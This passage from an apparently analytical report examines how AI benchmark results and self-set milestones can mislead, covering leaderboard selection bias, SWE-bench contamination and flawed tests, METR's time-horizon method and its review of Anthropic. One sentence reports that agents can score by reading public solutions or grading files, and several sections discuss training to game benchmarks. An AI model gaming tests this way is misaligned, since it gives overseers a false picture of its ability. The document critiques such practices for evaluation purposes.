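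The site's operators replied that the paper's simulation was flawed because it treated all the variants as equally good. They compared this to attributing a star basketball player's shooting record to luck. They also said that they publish ratings only for models that developers release, that any developer may test as many variants as it likes, and that some of the paper's numbers were wrong.

The first objection is sound. Suppose the variants' true quality also varies, with standard deviation τ. The best of n will then appear better than the average variant by m(n) · √(τ² + σ²), and the real share of this advantage is

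τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is the same ratio as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case. If τ and σ are both 15, the top scorer of 27 variants looks 42 points better than average but is really only 21 points better. With nine times as many votes per variant, σ falls to 5 and 90% of the apparent lead is real. Votes cast after release have no selection bias, so they gradually correct the remaining error. The operators have the better argument on this point, provided the released model is the one visitors tested.

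In April 2025, Meta advertised a rating for Llama 4 that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. That version ranked second on a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had misread their policy, and they changed their rules. More votes would not have removed the discrepancy, because visitors probably did prefer the experimental version's answers.

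Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. To measure the effect of this data, they trained models with and without it. When it made up 70% of the training mix, the win rate on a test built from the site's questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. An AI judge graded that test, so the gain may not translate directly into visitors' votes. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, didn't improve.

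### The rise of SWE-bench

Several of these routes may have affected scores on SWE-bench, probably the best-known test of AI coding. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere released it in October 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the system receives a user's bug report and the project's code from that time. It has to write a fix that passes the tests the project's programmers used, without seeing those tests. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems.

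In August 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's makers released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Claude 2 solved 4.4% of these, so screening alone more than doubled its score. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a gain of 67.3 points in one year. Some of the improvement came from the harness, because early entries wrote a fix in one pass from a few retrieved files, while later agents could search the code, run it and try again.

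There is good evidence that models had seen some of the material before. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues gave models the text of a bug report without the code and asked which file contained the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench projects and 53% on projects outside it. But the gap doesn't prove that the models knew the fixes. The SWE-bench projects are popular, and a model may know how their files are organised, as an experienced contributor does. That knowledge would also help real users of those projects.

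Answers can also be available during a test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists public solutions and readable grading files among the ways agents can score without having the intended ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some Verified tasks. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

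The 59.4% figure applies only to problems chosen because models failed them, and choosing problems this way selects more of the faulty ones, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the full 500. If no correct solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, so memorisation isn't needed to explain its result. A score well above 84% would be more suspicious, because the system would have to meet requirements missing from the problem descriptions.

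These flaws also make scores too low, while memorisation makes them too high. The audit supports OpenAI's conclusion that small differences near the top no longer mean much. It doesn't show how many points memorisation added or that the rise from 4.4% was mostly artificial.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Its problems are longer, and 731 of them are public. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and estimated that about 30% of the public problems were broken.

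That leaves about 512 sound problems out of 731. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved problems, so at least 75 of the broken ones must have counted as solved. Not every fault, then, makes a problem impossible. Some tests may be so lax that an incomplete fix passes, and others may require an unstated detail that a model can guess or has memorized.

We can still work out a lower limit for the gain on the sound problems. In the worst case, the new system solved all 219 broken problems and only 368 of the 512 sound ones, or 72%. The old system solved about 170 problems, and in the worst case all of them were sound, which gives 33%. The gain on sound problems is then

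72 − 33 = 39 points

compared with 57 points on the full set. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, broken problems can't explain most of the rise. Contamination, targeted training and better harnesses still could, and the audit doesn't separate these from ability. Nor does it settle whether the people who maintain a project would accept a fix that passes its tests.

OpenAI competes on these leaderboards, so it has an interest in which tests people trust. But it criticised both Verified, which it had helped create, and Pro, which it had recommended.

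### When training for a test is real progress

Developers who train for a test may make real progress if the test covers work that people want done. Shanley credits the TPC's tests with speeding up some improvements in database software, because they exposed faults that vendors then repaired for every customer. An agent that practises on thousands of software repairs may likewise learn to read error messages and check its own changes, which would help with most programming.

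Gains on a test reflect real progress only if they carry over to tasks the developer didn't train on, such as equally difficult software repairs from projects that appear in neither the test nor the training data. Any part of the gain that doesn't carry over is score inflation.

How much of a gain carries over to untrained tasks depends on which tasks we choose. Blocking greatly helped a physicist whose programs multiply matrices but didn't help someone compiling code. An agent's training on Python repairs may carry over to other Python projects, less to other programming languages and hardly at all to planning a new product. The result could support the claim that AI has become better at repairing Python software, but not that it has become better at intellectual work in general.

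A developer might answer that skills don't need to carry over, because it can buy training environments for every valuable kind of work. Progress would then be real in each field it trained for. But the trend would depend on the supply of environments, and forecasters couldn't extend it to work for which nobody has built a reliable automatic check.

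## Milestones that a developer sets and grades itself

SPEC and the TPC wrote the tests that computer and database companies prepared for, and rivals could challenge any result that looked suspiciously good. An AI developer that announces a goal and a deadline for its own research faces neither check. It chooses the wording, builds the system, decides what to measure and declares whether it has met the goal. OpenAI did all of this with its "automated research intern", which it promised for September 2026 and declared finished that month.

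Such a declaration can be honest and still tell outsiders little. Suppose they see a 50% chance that, by the deadline, the developer will have the kind of system they pictured when they heard the goal. If it does, it declares success with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, it declares success anyway with probability d, because the wording also fits something weaker. After a declaration, the chance that the system is the one they pictured is

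0.95 / (0.95 + d)

With d = 0.7, the chance rises only from 50% to 58%, while with d = 0.1 it rises to 90%. An admission of failure would be much more informative, since it would lower the chance from 50% to 14% even with d = 0.7.

### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal in an October 2025 livestream, along with a second goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The table compares three descriptions of the intern. The first comes from AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, the second from a summary of Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, and the third from OpenAI's announcement of success, *Research acceleration* (2026).

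| Date | Description of the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Runs experiments autonomously, analyses data and makes small discoveries, using hundreds of thousands of AI chips |
| March 2026 | Works autonomously on tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | Handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them long enough to occupy a skilled person for a few days |

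The task length stayed the same from March to September, but "autonomous" became "under human direction", the tasks became "well-defined", and the small discoveries were dropped.

The first two rows are in journalists' wording, so they don't prove that OpenAI weakened its definition, and it may never have had a precise one. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman had predicted an "intern-level" research assistant. Most people expect an intern to need direction, so the September definition is a fair reading of his prediction, but so are several stricter ones. The September definition also includes no success rate and no limit on human help. A system that completed one in five of the tasks lasting a few days could arguably meet it.

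Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If a researcher sets three agents to work on the same bug and keeps one answer, the time of all three is counted.

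Some of the other evidence comes closer to measuring results. Researchers who run experiments were each running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power. Researchers were asking for less help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours. Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and even eight hours is well short of the few days in the definition.

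OpenAI disclosed these limits itself. It called its measurements preliminary and expected overall progress to be slower than the individual figures suggest. It had obvious commercial reasons to announce success on time, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers that same weekend and called for a slowdown.

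The goal may also have sped up the work. Heaven reported that OpenAI had made a fully automated researcher its "North Star" and was combining its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) to build one. A target can produce real progress this way, as the chip roadmaps probably did. The evidence suggests that OpenAI has useful research agents and that its staff rely on them heavily, but it doesn't establish that these agents can do what people expected of the intern in 2025.

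The goal for March 2028 has the same weakness. AI Productivity described the promised system as a fully autonomous researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI described a system that "can work under human supervision", but did not say how much supervision.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's own R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads". Claude can lead a piece of work while people still supervise it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings.

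The index counts only work above a certain level of automation, so steady progress can look like a sudden leap, as it can under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose the degree to which Claude can take over a task follows a bell curve across tasks, and Claude leads every task above a fixed line. If the curve moves up by 1.68 standard deviations in six months, the share of tasks above the line rises from 1% to 26%. The same movement would have raised the share from almost zero to 1% in the previous six months, and would raise it from 26% to 85% in the next six.

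That makes forecasts from two points very unreliable. A straight line gives 51% for February 2027, the bell curve gives 85%, and another 26-fold rise is impossible. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by the blog thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. This could happen, but the index gives little basis for such precise dates.

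Small changes in the rater's generosity also shift the result more as the share grows. On the same bell curve, a rater who is more generous by half a standard deviation raises February's figure from 1% to 3%, but August's from 26% to 44%. A rater who is stricter by the same amount lowers August's figure to 13%. A model that rates work by models like itself may be too generous, and outside researchers could check this by rating a sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings.

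The share of projects that Claude leads can also rise because there is more work in total. Suppose people lead 99 of a team's 100 projects and Claude leads one. If Claude then takes on 34 small projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted, it leads 35 of 134, or 26%, while people still lead 99. Something like this does happen at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. How much this affects the index depends on how Anthropic weights small projects. The extra experiments may be valuable, but they don't mean that Claude has replaced people on a quarter of the old work.

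### Code written by AI

Companies more often report the share of their code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software after review. The two figures are from different years and may count code differently, so they aren't a reliable comparison of how automated the two companies are.

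AI's share of merged code doesn't measure output either. If a team merges 100 lines a day and AI's part goes from 25 to 80, the team still merges 100 lines. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In *When AI builds itself*, the company warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Agents may write 200 lines where a person would have written 50. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public.

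Even if every line were as good as before, the work as a whole would speed up less. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes into writing code, and s the factor by which AI speeds up the writing. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

With f = 40% and s = 8, the overall speedup is about 1.5. Even if the writing took no time, the speedup would be only 1.7, because people would have to plan, review and test as before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into this limit because human review of all the new code has become the bottleneck.

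### METR's review of Anthropic

METR had an unusual chance to check such claims from inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys. It also let the team interview about 15 employees. The team didn't test the unreleased models itself. It published its findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

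The main published estimate, by METR, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reported that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

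The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that it leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how task difficulty is distributed. If the index places the hardest tasks further apart, recent models seem to have improved faster. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

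METR warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Developers can also build training environments most easily for these tasks, so the index is likely to rise fastest where preparation is easiest. METR gave reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger. But some growth rates had increased again recently, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models were in practice.

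The outside grader also used the developer's own measure. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. Neither source shows that this happened, but a test Anthropic had never used would have been better evidence.

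Most of the METR team concluded from the index and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current speedup, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

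Comparing measures from the same company shows how much depends on what they count.

| What it measures | Reported speedup |
|---|---|
| How much faster a model makes a piece of training code run (April 2026) | about 52× |
| How much faster staff feel they do their own work (October 2026) | about 12× |
| Code merged per engineer | 8× |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index | about 1.9× |

METR treated the second figure as very weak evidence because it came from informal polls on Slack. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already called a smaller claim very unlikely, namely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times faster. Even so, the polls could be consistent with the index. By Amdahl's law, staff who do about half of the necessary work 12 times faster and the rest at the old speed finish all of it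 1.9 times faster.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold the causes of the speedup, but a weaker one to withhold every number that would help outsiders judge its size.

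### A threshold that Anthropic had reason not to meet

A developer that grades itself doesn't always want a high grade. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of research progress, and reaching it is a warning sign. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

A private version of the same report was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true value above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a value of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed in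 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's best estimate was below the threshold of two, so its public statement wasn't false. But the estimate was too close to the threshold, and too uncertain in both directions, to support a plain "not yet". Giving the estimate and its range would have been more informative.

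On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it declared the threshold met in a stock market filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. But if a company can apply a threshold to either a model or a forecast, the date on which it declares the threshold met depends partly on which it chooses.

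### The same model with two harnesses

Even when an outside organisation runs the test, one system can get two very different scores. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on its games test, ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The latter uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the information available to a model as it works.

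In a long game, an agent has to keep track of what it has tried and what happened. If it loses that information, it may repeat moves, and ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves heavily. Better context management could therefore raise the score a lot, even with the same model.

OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and said it wasn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own software may care most about the 99.9%, which the model and software achieved together, but someone drawing a trend line through different developers' models needs the 62.7%.

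Mixing scores from the two harnesses would more than double the apparent progress. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in July. Astra scored about 33 points higher with the standard harness, but the gain is about 70 points if its 99.9% score is used instead, and the extra 37 points come from the change of harness. However, the standard harness may understate what models can do when their developers give them suitable tools. Publishing both scores and naming the harnesses lets readers choose the figure that fits their question. If OpenAI had set the goal, run the test and announced only the 99.9%, nobody outside the company could have told how much of it came from the model.

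### What would make a self-set milestone informative

OpenAI could still make its 2028 goal easier to judge by publishing criteria before it has a candidate system. The criteria would state what kinds of research task count, how long they take a skilled person, what share the system must complete, and how many interventions and how much computing power it may use. This would lower d, the chance of declaring success with a weaker system than people had pictured.

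An outside group should then choose the tasks, keep them secret until the test and grade the results. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish a system that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds a quarter of the time. Before work begins, the grader should get the right to publish that rate. McCandlish's worry about giving other companies a road map matters less here, because a success rate doesn't reveal how a developer trained its model. A grader that depends on a developer for payment, or on its goodwill for the next review, may hesitate to fail it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but KSL notes that METR accepts access and free use of models from the companies it works with.

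Developers would also have to publish their failures. In OpenAI's chart of success rates, an AI system judged the outcomes, and the company left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported success rate is 67%, but if all the uncertain tasks failed, the true rate is 40%. The same applies to whole goals. A company that sets five independent goals, each with a 40% chance of success, will meet at least one with probability

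1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

so it will almost always have something to celebrate, and outsiders need the other four results to interpret the one it announces.

Graders should also be open about their own mistakes. When METR revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both versions, with an appendix on the differences. A developer could do the same with its definitions. If OpenAI decides in 2027 that its definition of an automated researcher was poor, it can adopt a better one, as long as it also reports whether the system meets the old one.

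## METR's time-horizon trend, step by step

On METR's chart, a time horizon of five hours refers to tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, not to how long an AI model can keep working. Models usually finish such tasks much faster. Because METR publishes its data, other researchers have recalculated the trend in many ways. Their estimates for individual models differ a lot, but their estimates of the long-run growth rate differ much less.

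### From attempts to hours

Most of the 2026 figures come from a test suite called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks that take from about a second to 30 hours. It consists of 66 very short software tasks, 157 mostly longer ones, and 5 AI research tasks from RE-Bench. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions.

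METR times skilled professionals as they attempt each task, typically recording about four attempts per task. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would make it two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

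Each AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, h is its 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The same equation is easier to read as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

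When t equals h, the odds are even. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Those two numbers give the curve a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On that curve, the model should pass about 85% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 71% at one-hour tasks and 33% at 16-hour tasks. So a horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean a company can hand over all its shorter tasks.

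Many tasks are variations of one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives tasks in larger families less weight. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts, and fits the curve again to each sample. For Opus 4.5 the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### How steady gains become exponential growth

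An idealised suite shows where the exponential comes from. There are roughly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. If the 228 tasks were spread evenly over them, each doubling would contain about 13 tasks, or 6% of the total. Away from the two ends of the suite, a model's total score S would then determine its horizon:

h ≈ 1 second × 2^(17S)

A score of 50% corresponds to a horizon of 6 minutes and a score of 80% to about 3.4 hours. Each 6-point gain doubles the horizon, so a score of 86% would correspond to about 7 hours.

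On this suite, a model series that gained 10 points every year would double its horizon about every seven months, the pace METR reported in 2025. The exponential growth in hours and the steady growth in points would describe the same results.

That makes the chart less dramatic, but not wrong. METR's logarithmic axis makes steady progress look like a straight line, but whether progress is steady depends on the models' results. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that developers will gain 10 points a year. If they gained 10 points one year, 5 the next and 2 the year after, the doubling time would lengthen and the line would bend, even on that axis.

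### Whether the exponential is built in

Shashwat Goel, an early critic of the chart, made a more serious charge in a post called "How to game the METR plot". In 2025 the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models. The topics of these tasks were public, and laboratories train for them anyway. The Decoder reported this as a complaint that the whole test "only covers 14 samples", but the suite then had about 170 tasks.

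The 14 tasks span two doublings of length, so there are 7 per doubling. Suppose a model passes half of the 14, and its developer then trains it on the topics they cover until it passes them all. If tasks of neighbouring lengths are equally scarce and β stays the same, the 7 extra passes double the model's horizon. Developers also have a motive to do this. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores.

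One extra doubling would badly distort a comparison between two rival models, but it would explain only a small part of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes in March 2023 to GPT-5's 3 hours in August 2025, which took between five and six doublings. Targeted training could explain most of that rise only if developers had trained for the shorter tasks as well, which they may have done to some extent. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, acknowledges in a note for METR that any automatically graded task can also serve as a training environment. Tasks would have to be more realistic than the laboratories' own environments to avoid overstating real-world ability at all, which he says is hard.

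METR's fitting procedure mostly rules out a stronger version of the charge, that METR creates the trend by adding longer tasks as models improve. METR fits each model separately and, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, doesn't use release dates in the fit. It uses the dates only to place the finished estimates on the chart.

Nor does h depend on the number of tasks at each length, provided the curve has the right shape. Let Sᵢ be the share of attempts a model passes on task i, pᵢ the share the curve predicts, and wᵢ the weight of the task. The best fit satisfies

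Σ wᵢpᵢ = Σ wᵢSᵢ

so it predicts the same weighted total of successes as the model achieved. If METR adds tasks of the same kind and length as existing ones, both sides rise by the same amount on average, and h stays where it was. An ordinary percentage score doesn't have this property. A model that passes 90% of 100 short tasks and 30% of 100 long ones scores 60%, but after METR adds 100 more long tasks it scores 50%.

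The slope of METR's trend depends on whether its short and long tasks are alike apart from length, although an exponential isn't built into the chart. If the longest tasks happened to suit AI models, the recent horizons would be too long and the line too steep. The line would be too shallow if those tasks defeated models for reasons unrelated to length. Kwa reports that horizons on visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on METR's main tasks, partly because the models perceive images poorly.

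### How much Claude Opus 4.6's horizon depends on the analysis

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee noted, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR had almost run out of tasks that the model couldn't do. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

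Barry, a researcher writing for METR in March 2026, examined how much of the 12 hours came from choices in the analysis. The fitting program had mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow and raised the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty on 3 March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The shape of the curve also means that better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them for no obvious reason. If the curve gives a success chance of 99.9%, one failure adds ten times as much to the fitting loss as a failure on a task with even odds, since −ln(0.001) is 6.9 and −ln(0.5) is 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore produces a shallower curve, which crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. When Barry counted every task under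 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Stray failures affect some other curves less. Barry tried eleven alternatives, some of which assumed no particular formula, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, and used it to predict the results on the omitted family. Giving every model the same β produced the best predictions and, by the note's figures, a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6.

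Another check left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, where the model has to make a program or training run perform as well as possible. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them.

| Public RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
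|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Speeding up code-writing in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Finding a scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Barry concluded that the scores were probably legitimate, although the pattern looks like what contamination would produce. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other optimisation tasks. Even so, five tasks of one kind raised the headline figure by two thirds. Someone interested in AI research may be happy to count them, but a horizon for software work in general probably shouldn't depend on them so heavily.

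The longest tasks also tend to look longer than they are. About 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task near the top of the list is therefore more likely to have an estimate that is too high than one that is too low. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This put Opus 4.6's horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone.

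The correction is very rough. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. A simpler check, capping task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so inflated lengths for the longest tasks can't fully explain their long horizons.

### Errors in the human times

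Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR timed a very small sample of testers, biased towards its own peers. Kwa accepts that different conventions for timing humans could change the time horizons by more than 25%, and that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's testers.

This kind of bias changes the level of a horizon but not necessarily the trend. If METR's testers take k times as long as typical professionals on every task, then every task time t is k times too large, and so is every horizon h. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up by log k without changing its slope. If k is 2, the chart would look about one doubling ahead of reality at every date.

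The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham raised a worry of this sort. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in their estimated times could make the 2025 acceleration look larger or smaller than it was. The effect on the whole trend is limited because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. Suppose the estimates are right for four-minute tasks but double the true length for tasks listed at 12 hours. The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours then looks like 7.5 doublings when it was really 6.5. An analyst who looks only at the last two doublings, from 3 to 12 hours, may be off by a much larger percentage.

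ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for these errors. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR leaves out failed human attempts because its testers often gave up for irrelevant reasons. Counting these attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

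ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. The noise Barry described has the opposite effect, making the longest tasks look longer than they are.

### Why a tenfold rise doesn't always mean the same thing

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They replaced log t with a flexible function f that can rise quickly at some lengths and slowly at others:

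log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

Each AI model has its own ability, α, but all of them share β and the function f. The researchers used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that f rises in a nearly straight line over most task lengths. It is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold rise, to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain.

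In a second version of the model, each task has its own difficulty, related tasks resemble one another, and repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. The last feature matters because METR's eight attempts at a task provide less information than eight independent attempts would. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

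Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on task families they had left out of the fit. On all twelve measures, both versions predicted the results better than METR's type of curve with a shared β, though much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The choice of curve matters less for the latest models, which are well past the flat region.

GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so the leading models crossed most of the flat region in those two years. When Nguyen and Fithian put their ability scores, α, on the same scale as METR's chart, the two were almost identical. Their own time horizons matched the chart less closely. By assuming a straight line, METR had ignored the flat region and in effect plotted ability, so its trend for that period lacks the exaggeration we might expect.

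The steady rise on the chart is therefore reasonable evidence that the models' ability on this suite has risen steadily. It is weaker evidence about hours, because the conversion from ability to human time is wrong in places. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that benchmark scores, which include ability scores, can show which of two models is better without showing by how much. METR's chart was appealing because hours seemed to solve this problem.

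f may not stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. Some month-long tasks may be long only because they repeat the same few operations many times. If a new suite contained mostly tasks like these, a small improvement might raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 30 hours to 300.

### When a model cheats

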